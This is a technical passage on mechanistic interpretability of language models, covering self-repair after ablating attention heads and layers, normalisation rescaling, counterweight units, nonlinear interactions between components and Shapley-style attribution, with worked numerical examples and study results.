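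Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR because half of its weight falls on circuits that contain more than half of the network, and even a random ranking gets about 0.25 from this range. They propose *compactness*, which measures how often a circuit prefers the right answer to the counterfactual one and gives small circuits much more weight. On this measure, integrated gradients matched or slightly beat the standard version of their method for some kinds of component, and the trained ranking scored higher only when they drew small circuits more often in training.

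## Why the output often falls less than predicted

Even when experimenters measure the effect of an ablation exactly, the output often changes much less than they would expect from the component's own contribution. Wang and colleagues noticed this in the name task. When they removed heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 of GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads copy the right name to the output.

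With the three heads still removed, the researchers repeated their path patching and found that other heads now had direct effects on the logits. They picked the eight strongest and called them Backup Name Mover Heads. In ordinary runs, four of the eight behave much like the original three, two attend equally to both names, one favours the first mention of the subject, and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses.

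Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, also removed the three name movers, and the logit difference fell by 0.28 from 2.57, about 11%. They then searched for heads whose removal does more damage once the name movers are gone. When they froze these heads' outputs at their ordinary values and removed the name movers again, the logit difference dropped sharply. So the output normally falls only a little largely because these heads change what they write when the name movers are removed.

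### Self-repair as a difference between two effects

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the gap as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit after an ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated component's own direct contribution to that logit. In other words, self-repair is the total effect minus the direct effect.

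Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit, and we ablate it by replacing its output with its output on unrelated text, which contributes almost nothing to that logit. The direct effect of the ablation is then −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the network has offset 60% of the direct effect.

If the experimenter freezes the normalisation factor, the total effect minus the direct effect exactly equals the indirect effect. So self-repair is mostly a name for an indirect effect that opposes the direct one. The experimenter can't identify the cause from the score, since both of the earlier toy circuits would score +3.

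The score can also be negative. If the head contributes 0.5 but the logit falls by 0.8, the score is −0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, because later components do worse without the head's output. But if the head was lowering the right token's logit before ablation, a negative score means that other components have compensated.

### Removing whole layers

McGrath and colleagues gave the phenomenon its best-known name, the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". On each prompt they replaced the output of one whole attention or MLP layer with its output on 15 other prompts in turn. They then added up how much the direct effects of the later layers had changed:

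$$\text{compensation} = \sum_{\text{later attention}} \Delta\text{DE} + \sum_{\text{later MLPs}} \Delta\text{DE}$$

In the researchers' examples, removing an important attention layer made a later one, layer 20, contribute much more to the answer, while most other attention layers hardly changed. Many late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the most likely token also lowered it less than before.

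Together these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit when the ablated layer was in the middle of the network. Loss and compensation were most closely related for attention layer 23 of 32, where the compensation explained 92% of the variance across prompts. Almost all of the response to removing that layer came from MLPs that opposed the answer less. Increased contributions from other attention layers mattered more when the ablated layer was earlier.

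Self-repair doesn't require dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network so that the rest learns to work without them. Wang and colleagues had guessed that dropout caused self-repair, but the Chinchilla model shows self-repair and was trained without dropout. Dropout may still contribute to self-repair in other models. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself might occasionally break components and so reward robustness.

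### Removing single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text, so Rushing and Nanda ablated one attention head at a time on broader text. They tested Pythia-1B on a million tokens of The Pile, the model's training data, and ran similar tests on other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama. Because most heads contribute little to most tokens, they focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect.

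Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was rarely complete. No single percentage described it, and it varied greatly from token to token. Head L20H14 of Pythia-410M had large direct effects on some tokens, but these effects were not clearly related to how much the logit changed when the researchers removed the head. On some tokens, removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. A head's average repair can therefore be a poor guide to what happens on any one prompt.

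Rushing and Nanda traced part of the repair to what they call anti-erasure. Some individual MLP neurons normally erase what a head wrote. Without the head, these neurons have less to erase, so the logit falls by less than the head contributed. The erased head in the 4-layer model discussed earlier should show the same pattern.

A few neurons accounted for much of this repair on any given token. The last MLP of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, and in over 40% of cases a single one of them compensated for at least 10% of the direct effect of head L30H8. In most of the models, the top neurons usually had negative contributions before the ablation, as anti-erasure requires. The top neurons differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that repaired the most on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

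Picking the strongest repairers after the fact exaggerates their role, because some of the thousands of neurons will always have changed in the helpful direction. In one study, the contributions of roughly 40% of the neurons changed by small amounts that largely cancelled out. The changes in the top neurons can therefore add up to more than the layer's total repair, because changes in the other neurons offset the excess.

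### Repair without any later component

Some of the heads that showed self-repair in Pythia-1B were in the last layer. In that model, a layer's attention heads and MLP run in parallel, so no other component receives the output of a last-layer head. Only the final normalisation can respond to its removal.

To see how, let $x$ be the final vector, $w$ the direction of the right token, and $S$ the normalisation factor (the earlier $\sigma$). An ablation changes $x$ by $\Delta h$ and the factor to $S'$. Leaving aside the constant term, the new logit is

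$$\text{logit}' = \frac{(x + \Delta h)\cdot w}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\frac{x\cdot w}{S} + \frac{\Delta h\cdot w}{S}\right) = \frac{S}{S'}\big(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}\big)$$

Subtracting the original logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If the vector gets shorter, $S/S'$ is above 1, so the first term raises a positive logit and the second term magnifies the loss of the head's contribution. The increase is usually larger than the added loss because the whole logit is usually larger than one head's contribution to it.

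The earlier two-dimensional example shows how large this can be. The head writes (3, 0), everything else writes (1, 2), and the answer's direction is (1, 0). Removing the head lowers the normalisation factor from 3.162 to 1.581, so $S/S'$ is 2. The original logit was 1.265 and the head's share was 0.949, which gives

$$\Delta\text{logit} = (2 - 1)\times 1.265 + 2\times(-0.949) = -0.632$$

The output falls by 0.316 less than the 0.949 that the direct effect predicts. This self-repair is a third of the head's contribution, even though no later component contributed to it.

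Whether this counts as repair depends on the output metric. Subtracting $\Delta\text{DE}$ from the formula leaves

$$\text{self-repair from normalisation} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\big(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}\big)$$

The second bracket is what would remain of the logit if the factor were frozen. In the example, 0.316 remains, and the rescaling doubles it. The difference between the answer's logit and the rival's starts at 0.632, and removing the head with the factor frozen would bring it to −0.316. The rescaling doubles this too, so the difference falls by 1.265 instead of 0.949. The same ablation shows self-repair on the answer's logit, but the rescaling increases its effect on the logit difference.

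In real models the vector usually shrinks. For one last-layer head of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, $S/S'$ was above 1 in 90.66% of cases with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda suggest that components that promote the same next token tend to write in similar directions, so removing one shortens the sum. Even a ratio of 1.02 would widen a gap of 10 between two logits by 0.2. Zero-ablating another last-layer head sometimes rescaled the vector enough to raise the correct token's logit, even though the head's direct effect on that logit had been positive.

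### Ablation as a dose

The rescaling is a side effect of the ablation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that erasing neurons and backup heads aren't responding to damage either, though they seem to be. According to the paper, these units were already counteracting the signal in the ordinary run, and removing the signal only leaves them less to counteract. The paper calls such units *counterweights*.

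An ordinary ablation compares only two states, so it can't show whether a unit switches on after damage or always responds in proportion to the signal. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal in steps. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the attribute asserted. In each model they identified a core of one or two MLP neurons that carried much of the verdict. Swapping the core's activations between the two statements in a pair removed 53–57% of the model's preference for the right verdict.

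If the core's activation is $a$ on the statement under study and $a'$ on its partner, setting it to some value $v$ amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the core unchanged, 0 puts it halfway between the two statements, and −1 gives it the partner's value. Any ablation of the core therefore has a place on this scale, but not a fixed one. Here are two made-up pairs of statements, with an average activation of 3.4 over the whole dataset:

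| Value given to the core | Dose if $a = 5$ and $a' = 1$ | Dose if $a = 3.5$ and $a' = 2.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| its ordinary value | 1 | 1 |
| the midpoint, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| the partner's value | −1 | −1 |
| the dataset average, 3.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| zero | −1.5 | −6 |

Mean ablation leaves most of the signal in place for the second pair, while zero ablation pushes the core far past its value on the opposite statement. Such differences in ablation strength could explain some of the variation in self-repair from prompt to prompt.

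### A fixed gain for each unit

To measure what a later unit does at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues set the core to that dose and then replace the unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, where they have given the core the mirror-image dose. The unit's contribution $E$ is the resulting fall in the preference for the right verdict. They propose that

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

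where "own" is the contribution that doesn't depend on the core and $\gamma$ is a fixed gain. A negative gain makes the unit a counterweight. A positive gain makes it a *relay*, which passes the core's signal on.

For example, one neuron in layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B has an own contribution of −1.79 and a gain of −1.16. The line gives −2.95 in the ordinary run, −1.79 at a dose of 0, and −0.63 at a dose of −1. An experimenter who compared only the ordinary run with the dose of −1 would record 2.32 logits of repair, even though the neuron's contribution is against the right verdict throughout this range.

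The researchers tested 81 units that come after the core. The gain reliably differed from zero for 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. They fitted each line to the responses at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the responses at doses in between. The lines explained 65–91% of the variance in the new measurements, depending on the model. Responses levelled off beyond a dose of −1, so the researchers claim the law only for doses between −1 and 1.

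They also applied it to the name task in GPT-2 small, with heads 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and 300 pairs of prompts in which the names are swapped. Ten heads of the known circuit lie in later layers. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7, which normally pushes against the right name, had a gain of −0.886, seven times the size of the next largest. Two heads had gains too small to distinguish from zero, and head 11.10 had a curved response. That response became nearly straight when the researchers added 10.7 to the core, which suggests that 11.10 was reacting mainly to 10.7.

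### Does the law rule out backups?

There is good evidence that the response is smooth, but it doesn't show that the response is linear. The 68 units are those whose gain differs from zero, which could also be true of units with a curved response. On the intermediate doses, a quadratic curve had about a sixth of the straight line's error. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't favour a line over other smooth curves.

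Each point in the fits is also a mean over 478 to 598 pairs of statements, so a unit's average contribution would rise gradually even if the unit switched on suddenly at a different dose for each pair. Ruling this out would require dose curves for individual prompts.

A unit with a negative gain also doesn't necessarily oppose the answer in the ordinary run. Suppose a head has an own contribution of 0.5 and a gain of −0.5. It contributes 0 at a dose of 1, 0.5 at a dose of 0, and 1 at a dose of −1. This head fits the law exactly, and Ahmad and colleagues would class it as a counterweight, but it contributes nothing until someone disturbs the core. Gong and colleagues call this a dormant backup. The law is evidence against a sudden switch, but it allows for components that start to help only after an ablation.

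*Copy Suppression* (2023) analyzes the weights of GPT-2 small and suggests how both descriptions can be true of it. The name movers' output makes the negative heads attend more to the right name, which they then suppress. The same output makes the backup heads attend less to that name. Removing the name movers therefore weakens the suppression and lets the backup heads copy the name. The name movers already influence the backup heads before the ablation, as Ahmad and colleagues say, but the copying increases afterwards. Whether to call this increase recruitment is largely a matter of wording.

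It is also unclear how widely this account applies. Ahmad and colleagues chose units that promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may differ among other units. Most of the evidence comes from one true-or-false task, measured at a single token. They also measured contributions as total effects, which can't simply be added up, so their results don't show what fraction of a model's self-repair the counterweights account for.

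Rushing and Nanda propose a broader mechanism that would produce much the same behaviour. In their *iterative inference* hypothesis, the current vector is a guess that each layer improves. Several heads can do the same job, and the output of the first one to do it also marks the job as done. In support, they report that backup heads in GPT-2 small start copying names when given the vector that the name movers normally read. A head in GPT-2 medium also writes less when they add its own output to its input. But heads that track the previous token or continue repeated text don't seem to show self-repair, so the hypothesis can't describe every head.

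### How much comes from released suppression

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divide the repair exactly, using direct effects. They set the outputs of heads that copy the right name to zero and write

$$\text{repair} = R + B + N$$

$R$ is the change in the contributions of heads known to suppress the predicted name, $B$ is the net change in all remaining heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation.

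In GPT-2 XL, removing ten copying heads produced 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.32 came from released suppression and 0.51 from the other components, which leaves about 0.14 for the normalisation. So the recognised suppressors account for about a third of the repair. This doesn't refute Ahmad and colleagues, because $B$ combines components that help more with components that oppose less. Separating the two would require knowing the sign of each component's contribution before the ablation.

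The balance changed with size. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models, trained on the same data in the same order, after removing enough copying heads to take away 0.5 logits of direct contribution:

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression in the ordinary run | about 1.1 logits | 0.2 logits |
| Share of the loss left after its release | 27% | nearly 90% |
| Final change in the logit difference | +0.05 | −0.38 |

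The smallest model slightly overcompensated for the loss, while about three quarters of the loss remained in the largest. The small models had more suppression to release, and their other heads also responded more strongly. In a separate test with a loss of about 0.8 logits, the net response of these other heads offset about 80% of the loss that remained after the release in the smallest model, but only 9% in the largest.

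The trend also appeared in OPT, another family of models, but size can't be the only factor. McGrath and colleagues found about 70% repair in a 7-billion-parameter model. They studied a different model and task, and removed whole layers.

Gupta and colleagues also found self-repair after damaging heads without removing them. In Pythia-410M, they stored the weights of ten copying heads at low precision, using deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. Self-repair can therefore occur even when an experiment doesn't insert a foreign value into the network.

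### Conflicting figures for normalisation

Rushing and Nanda estimate the role of normalisation at "possibly 30%", whereas Ahmad and colleagues put it at no more than 4.5%. The percentages have different denominators:

| Study | Intervention | Normalisation's effect | As a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | resample ablation of a head | around 30% | the head's direct effect |
| Gupta and colleagues | zero ablation of ten heads | about 14% | the total repair |
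| Ahmad and colleagues | swapping or overshooting the core | at most 4.5% | the change in one later unit's contribution |

Rushing and Nanda sometimes describe their 30% as a share of the self-repair, but they calculated it by dividing by the direct effect. They also capped the value for each token between 0 and 100%, because the raw ratios were extreme. Capping can create a positive average from noise. If three tokens have values of 300%, −150% and −150%, the plain average is 0, but the capped average is 33%. Rushing and Nanda say the figure is better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how large it is.

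The interventions also differ. Deleting a head usually shortens the final vector, but swapping the core replaces one signal with another of similar size, so the vector needn't shrink, and in some swaps it grew. For this reason, Ahmad and colleagues warn that their result doesn't carry over to deletions.

It may matter even more that Rushing and Nanda's formula applies the rescaling to the whole logit, while Ahmad and colleagues calculate how it changes one unit's contribution. With a ratio of 1.02, a logit of 10 rises by 0.2, but a contribution of −1.4 changes by only 0.03. The 4.5% limit is good evidence that rescaling doesn't explain why the counterweights change, but it provides little evidence about how much rescaling protects the output after an ordinary ablation.

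### What a small ablation effect implies

A small total effect means that, on the tested prompts and with the chosen replacement, the output hardly depends on the component as long as the rest of the network can respond. It doesn't justify deleting several such components together. When Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers along with the eight backups, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects. A small effect also doesn't justify deleting the corresponding heads in a larger model, where the remaining components may compensate less.

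A small drop in the output doesn't show that the component did little in the ordinary run, because other components may have repaired the loss. Rushing and Nanda think this is a limited problem for finding circuits, because a few components matter far more than the rest. A head with a direct contribution of 3 still has a total effect of 0.9 if other components repair 70% of its loss, and it would stand out in most rankings. The risk of missing a component is greater near the cutoff. A head that contributes 0.5 and is 80% repaired has an effect of 0.1, and would rank below an unrepaired head that contributes 0.2.

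Researchers can often find the source of the repair with a few more measurements. In the earlier example, removing the head with a direct contribution of 0.5 lowers the logit by 0.2. If the logit falls by 0.3 when they repeat the ablation with the final normalisation factor frozen, the rescaling accounts for 0.1 of the repair and later components for 0.2. If one later head accounts for all of that 0.2, its contribution before the ablation shows what kind of repair it was. A change from −0.3 to −0.1 means that the head lowers the answer's logit less, while a change from 0.1 to 0.3 means that it raises the logit more.

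## Components whose effects do not add up

When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and their backups together, they did nearly twice as much damage as the separate effects predicted. The difference between a joint effect and the sum of the separate effects is the interaction. For two components $A$ and $B$ with replacement values $A'$ and $B'$, an experimenter can measure it with four runs:

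$$I = Y(A', B') - Y(A', B) - Y(A, B') + Y(A, B)$$

If both components help the answer, a negative interaction means that removing both does more damage than the sum of their separate effects, and a positive interaction means that it does less.

In the earlier example with $Y = 2A + M + A \cdot M$, the interaction was +1 only because $M$ stayed fixed when $A$ alone was replaced. $M$ copies $A$ in that example, so if $M$ can respond, replacing $A$ alone already changes the output by −4, and the interaction rises to +2.

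The same thing happens in a purely linear network. If $Y = A + M$ and $M$ copies $A$, the separate effects of $A$ and $M$ are −2 and −1 and their joint effect is −2, so the interaction is +1. It arises because the separate effects count the loss of $M$ twice, once in the effect of $M$ and once in the effect of $A$. Anyone who reports an interaction between components in different layers should therefore say whether the later component could respond when only the earlier one was replaced.

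### Where interactions come from in a transformer

The direct effects of different components always add up when the normalisation factor is frozen, because each effect is one term in a sum. Interactions that remain when the later component is held fixed come from computations that combine earlier outputs nonlinearly.

Attention is one of these, because a head multiplies weights by values. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on "Mary", and the value there would add 3 to the logit difference at a weight of 1, so the head contributes 2.7. On the counterfactual prompt, the weight is 0.1 and the value would add 1 at a weight of 1. Replacing the weight alone changes the contribution to 0.3, replacing the value alone changes it to 0.9, and replacing both changes it to 0.1. The separate effects, −2.4 and −1.8, sum to −4.2, but the joint effect is −2.6, so the interaction is +1.6.

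MLPs produce interactions because a neuron's activation isn't proportional to its input. If two heads each add 1 to a neuron's input and the neuron outputs only the amount above 1, its activation is 1. Removing either head reduces the activation to 0, and it stays at 0 if the other is removed too.

Normalisation can also produce a large interaction, even between components in the last layer. For example, suppose a model uses RMSNorm on vectors with two entries, and its answer direction is (1, 0). Two heads each write (2, 0), and the other components write a total of (0, 2). The final vector is (4, 2), the normalisation factor is 3.162 and the answer's logit is 1.265. Without one head, the vector is (2, 2), the factor is 2 and the logit is 1. Without both heads, the logit is 0. Removing either head alone changes the logit by −0.265, but removing both changes it by −1.265, more than twice the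 sum of the separate effects. If the experimenter freezes the factor at 3.162, removing either head changes the logit by −0.632, and the two effects add up exactly.

### AND gates, OR gates and the direction of patching

Logic gates are extreme cases of interaction. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are present, like the neuron with the threshold. An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is present. A neuron could implement an OR gate by activating only when both inputs are missing and lowering the output when it activates.

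Which of these gates an experimenter can detect depends on the direction of patching. Heimersheim and Nanda use *noising* for inserting a counterfactual value into a run on the clean prompt, and *denoising* for inserting a clean value into a run on the counterfactual prompt. If the clean prompt supplies both inputs and the counterfactual prompt supplies neither, the effects are:

| | AND gate | OR gate | Plain sum |
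|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt one input | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Corrupt both inputs | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Restore one input | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Restore both inputs | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Either input of an OR gate is enough to produce the output, so corrupting components one at a time misses both inputs, while restoring just one of them recovers the output fully. An AND gate needs both inputs, so corrupting either one removes the output, but restoring components one at a time has no effect and misses both.

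The two directions are linked by the interaction. Adding the effect of restoring $A$ to the effect of corrupting $A$ gives

$$\big[Y(A, B') - Y(A', B')\big] + \big[Y(A', B) - Y(A, B)\big] = -I$$

In a full network, $B$ can stand for everything the change of prompt affects other than through $A$. An experimenter can therefore calculate $A$'s interaction with the rest of the network by patching only $A$, once in each direction. The result doesn't show which other components are involved.

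Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether an activation is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it. Neither property implies the other. They illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A first-layer head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Replacing the activation of the head, the neuron or either word's embedding with its value from a prompt of random words breaks the completion. Of these four activations, only the neuron's restores the completion when patched on its own into a run on random words.

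The neuron is sufficient because its clean activation already reflects everything that the earlier components did. A successful restoration shows that the restored activations form a cross-section of the circuit, which carries all the information that differs between the prompts. The earlier components may still be important. The processing common to both prompts was already working before the restoration, so "sufficient" doesn't mean that the neuron could produce the answer by itself.

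### Sorting a circuit's connections into gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, searched for a circuit twice, once by corrupting edges and once by restoring them, keeping about the same number of edges each time. They labelled an edge AND if only the corrupting search found it, OR if only the restoring search did, and ADDER if both did.

They then tested the labels on the name task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same component and measuring how much the output probabilities changed. For AND gates, removing two edges had about the same effect as removing one. For ADDER gates, removing two had a much larger effect. Removing one OR edge had little effect, but this is weak evidence because an edge only gets the OR label if corrupting it has little effect.

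The distinction between AND and OR gates affects what a circuit should contain. A circuit is *faithful* if it can do the task when everything else is ablated, and *complete* if ablating it destroys the behaviour. A faithful circuit needs only one edge into each OR gate, but a complete circuit needs all of them. With AND gates, a faithful circuit needs every edge into the gate and a complete one needs only one. Researchers who look for the smallest faithful circuit will therefore tend to leave out redundant parts.

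Which redundant parts they leave out can depend on chance. Suppose a search corrupts edges one by one and drops those that don't change the output. When two edges feed into an OR gate, the search drops whichever it tests first and keeps the other, which has become necessary. Chen and colleagues ran each search with 30 random seeds and compared the resulting circuits of 1,000 edges on the name task. With a search of this kind, the circuits differed by 21.8 more edges on average when the researchers only corrupted edges than when they used both directions. The increase was 89.6 edges for a method that trains a mask over the edges, but only 4.7 for edge attribution patching, which misses both edges into an OR gate regardless of order.

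The AND gates in the name task usually receive edges from components with different functions, while the OR gates almost always receive edges from components with the same function. We would expect this if backup heads act as alternatives to each other. The ADDER gates contributed much more to the output than the AND or OR gates, in line with Heimersheim and Nanda's experience that most patching effects roughly add up when measured in logits.

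It is less clear how common each kind of gate is, because the proportions depend heavily on the method. Searching edge by edge gave nearly equal numbers of all three labels, but training a mask gave far more ADDER edges. The labels also depend on where the searches stop. If one search keeps many more edges than the other, some ADDER edges will get the wrong label. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the same number of edges in both searches, but this doesn't guarantee correct labels, and an edge whose effect is partly additive still gets only one label. They also found that using both directions made circuits more complete but no more faithful, and concede that this makes it hard to show a practical advantage.

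### Dividing a joint effect

If two components have a joint effect of 4 but separate effects of 3 and 2, there are several ways to divide the 4 between them. One is to remove the components one at a time and credit each with the further drop it causes. Another is the Shapley value, which averages these credits over all orders. The table gives each drop as a positive number, with the first component's share before the second's. The last column treats $M$ as a separate component that doesn't respond to $A$.

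| | AND gate | OR gate | $2A + M + A \cdot M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each removed alone | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 3 and 2 |
| First component removed first | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
| Second component removed first | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.5 and 1.5 |
| Joint effect | 1 | 1 | 4 |

If each input to a gate is removed separately and the effects are added, the sum is twice the effect of removing both inputs for an AND gate, and zero for an OR gate. Removing the inputs one after another always gives the right total, but each input's share depends on the order of removal, which is arbitrary. The Shapley value avoids both problems, but it gives the same answer for AND and OR gates, even though they respond to patching in opposite ways.

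For $n$ components, let $v(S)$ be the output when the components in $S$ are intact and the rest are replaced. The Shapley value of component $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[v(P \cup \{i\}) - v(P)\big]$$

where $P$ is the set of components that come before $i$ in the order. This is the only division that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- The shares add up to the joint effect of replacing everything.
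- Two components that make the same difference in every combination get equal shares.
- A component that never makes a difference gets zero.
- If the output metric is a sum of two metrics, each component's share is the sum of its shares for the two.

An exact calculation requires the output for every combination of intact and replaced components, which takes $2^n$ runs for $n$ components. Ten components take 1,024 runs, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small take about $2 \times 10^{43}$. The calculation is practical when there are only a few parts. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses it to divide the effect of one head among its queries, keys and values, which requires eight combinations per head.

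A cheaper approximation keeps only single components and pairs:

$$\phi_i \approx \Delta(i) + \frac12 \sum_{j \neq i} \Delta(i, j)$$

Here $\Delta(i)$ is the effect of restoring $i$ when everything else is replaced, and $\Delta(i,j)$ is the interaction of $i$ and $j$ in that state. In the example, $A$ gets 2.5, which is 2 plus half of the interaction. Measuring all the pairs of heads in GPT-2 small would take 10,296 runs.

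*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) applies this formula to attention heads without intervening on them. It uses the entropy (unpredictability) of the positions that the heads attend to most, instead of the output. A large interaction in that study shows that two heads' attention patterns are statistically related, but the heads' effects on the output might still add up exactly.

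### Sampling combinations of components

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) estimated Shapley values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. (A filter is like a neuron that the network applies at every position in the image.) They removed filters in random orders, replacing each one's output with its average, and recorded how much accuracy changed at each step. To save time, they ended each sequence of removals once accuracy fell below a threshold, and stopped sampling filters that were clearly inside or outside the top 100. Each shortcut made the calculation roughly ten times faster.

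Removing the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values lowered the network's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. The network depends on the filters with high Shapley values, but these results don't show whether Shapley values identify such filters better than removing one filter at a time would.

A common objection to Shapley values is that they average over combinations that never occur. In a random order, a component is equally likely to be in any position, so about half of the comparisons behind its Shapley value come from networks in which most of the other components have been replaced. Such networks barely work, which is why Ghorbani and Zou could end their sequences early. A filter's effect in one of these networks is weak evidence of its effect in an intact one. So although a Shapley value is a fair share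 of the joint effect, in the sense of the four axioms, it doesn't describe any computation that the network carries out.

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, stayed closer to the intact network. Their method, COAR, removes a random 5–10% of the components many times and fits a linear model to the results:

$$\text{output} \approx b + \sum_{i\ \text{intact}} w_i$$

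The weight $w_i$ is the component's score. In the example with $A$ and $M$, fitting the model to all four combinations gives weights of 2.5 and 1.5, the same as the Shapley values. Its prediction for each run is off by 0.25, a quarter of the interaction, because no linear model can represent the product. With more components, COAR's weights generally differ from the Shapley values, since COAR doesn't sample the heavily damaged networks.

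The researchers tested COAR on ResNet-50, an image classifier with 22,720 filters, using 100,000 random removals for each image. They then removed new random sets of 5% of the filters. COAR's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the results, compared with 0.34 for predictions that added up the effects of removing single filters. On a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, COAR's correlation was 0.74 when they removed 10% of the filters, as in the data used for fitting, and 0.68 when they removed 15%.

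So the effects of removing single components were poor predictors of the effect of removing several together, and better-chosen additive scores predicted it much more accurately. But a correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half of the variance unexplained. Some of this is probably due to interactions between components, and some to error in estimating so many weights. Shah and colleagues accept that the linear model is misspecified and defend it on the basis of its predictions. The scores were also useful for editing the network. Removing eight filters chosen with them lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% while preserving its overall accuracy.

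### Testing sets of heads together

Another approach is to measure the effect of a whole set of components without dividing it among them. Li and colleagues did this in their study of prompts made of the symbols B and C. The effect they wanted to explain was the change in the model's preference between two words when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150. They built sets of heads one head at a time, and at each step intervened on the whole set to calculate two scores. The *removal* score is the fraction of the effect that disappears when the heads' outputs are set to zero. The *recovery* score measures how closely they could reproduce the effect by giving the heads their average outputs from prompts with the other number of Bs.

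They compared these sets with sets of the same size chosen only by the heads' direct logit attributions:

| Order of the symbols | Chosen by joint tests: removal, recovery | Chosen by attribution: removal, recovery |
|---|---|---|
| All Cs first | 0.655, 0.759 | 0.704, 0.648 |
| Alternating | 0.916, 0.914 | 0.934, 0.831 |
| Random | 0.866, 0.823 | 0.895, 0.716 |

In all three cases, ablation favours the heads chosen by attribution and patching favours the heads chosen by joint tests. If the heads' direct contributions added up, a set's removal and recovery scores would be equal, because both would depend only on the sum of its attributions. The gaps between the scores therefore come from the normalisation and from later components that respond to the intervention.

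Adding up attributions was still a reasonable approximation. Across 500 sets of heads for each order of the symbols, the summed attributions correlated at 0.84–0.92 with the effect of ablating the set and at 0.76–0.88 with the effect of patching it.

Li and colleagues also found that adding a head to a set lowered the combined score in 17–31% of the cases they tested. These drops don't necessarily mean that the heads interact, because the scores penalise totals above 1. If a set accounts for 0.9 of the effect and the next head adds 0.3, the total is 1.2 and the score falls from 0.9 to 0.8, even though the contributions add up exactly.

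Ablation and patching can disagree on a single prompt even when components don't interact. Suppose two heads each add 1 to the logit difference on the clean prompt and −2 on the counterfactual prompt, and nothing else contributes. Ablating one head lowers the logit difference from 2 to 1, so the answer stays the same. Patching one head lowers it to −1, so the answer changes. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, for any number of components from two up, patching any one of them can change the decision even though ablating any one of them does not.

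*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compared patching and ablation scores for five circuits in a pretrained model. The two scores for each circuit differed by 0.224 to 0.852. In the three circuits that contained both a head and an MLP, the study also ablated one of each at the same time and compared the effect with the sum of their separate effects. It found no rule that predicted the sign of the difference, but three circuits are too few to show that none exists.

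Researchers often switch from one kind of test to the other within a study. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) selects heads by estimating the effect of restoring each one on a corrupted prompt, then measures their importance by removing growing sets of them from clean prompts. The two tests differ in the direction of the intervention, the replacement value and the number of heads changed at once, so a head's rank in the first needn't match its importance in the second. The paper notes that the interventions differ and bases its claims about behaviour on the removals.

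### Cross-terms in gradient estimates

Gradient estimates for single components omit interactions too. When an experimenter patches $A$ and $B$ together, changing them by $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$, the second-order estimate of the joint effect is

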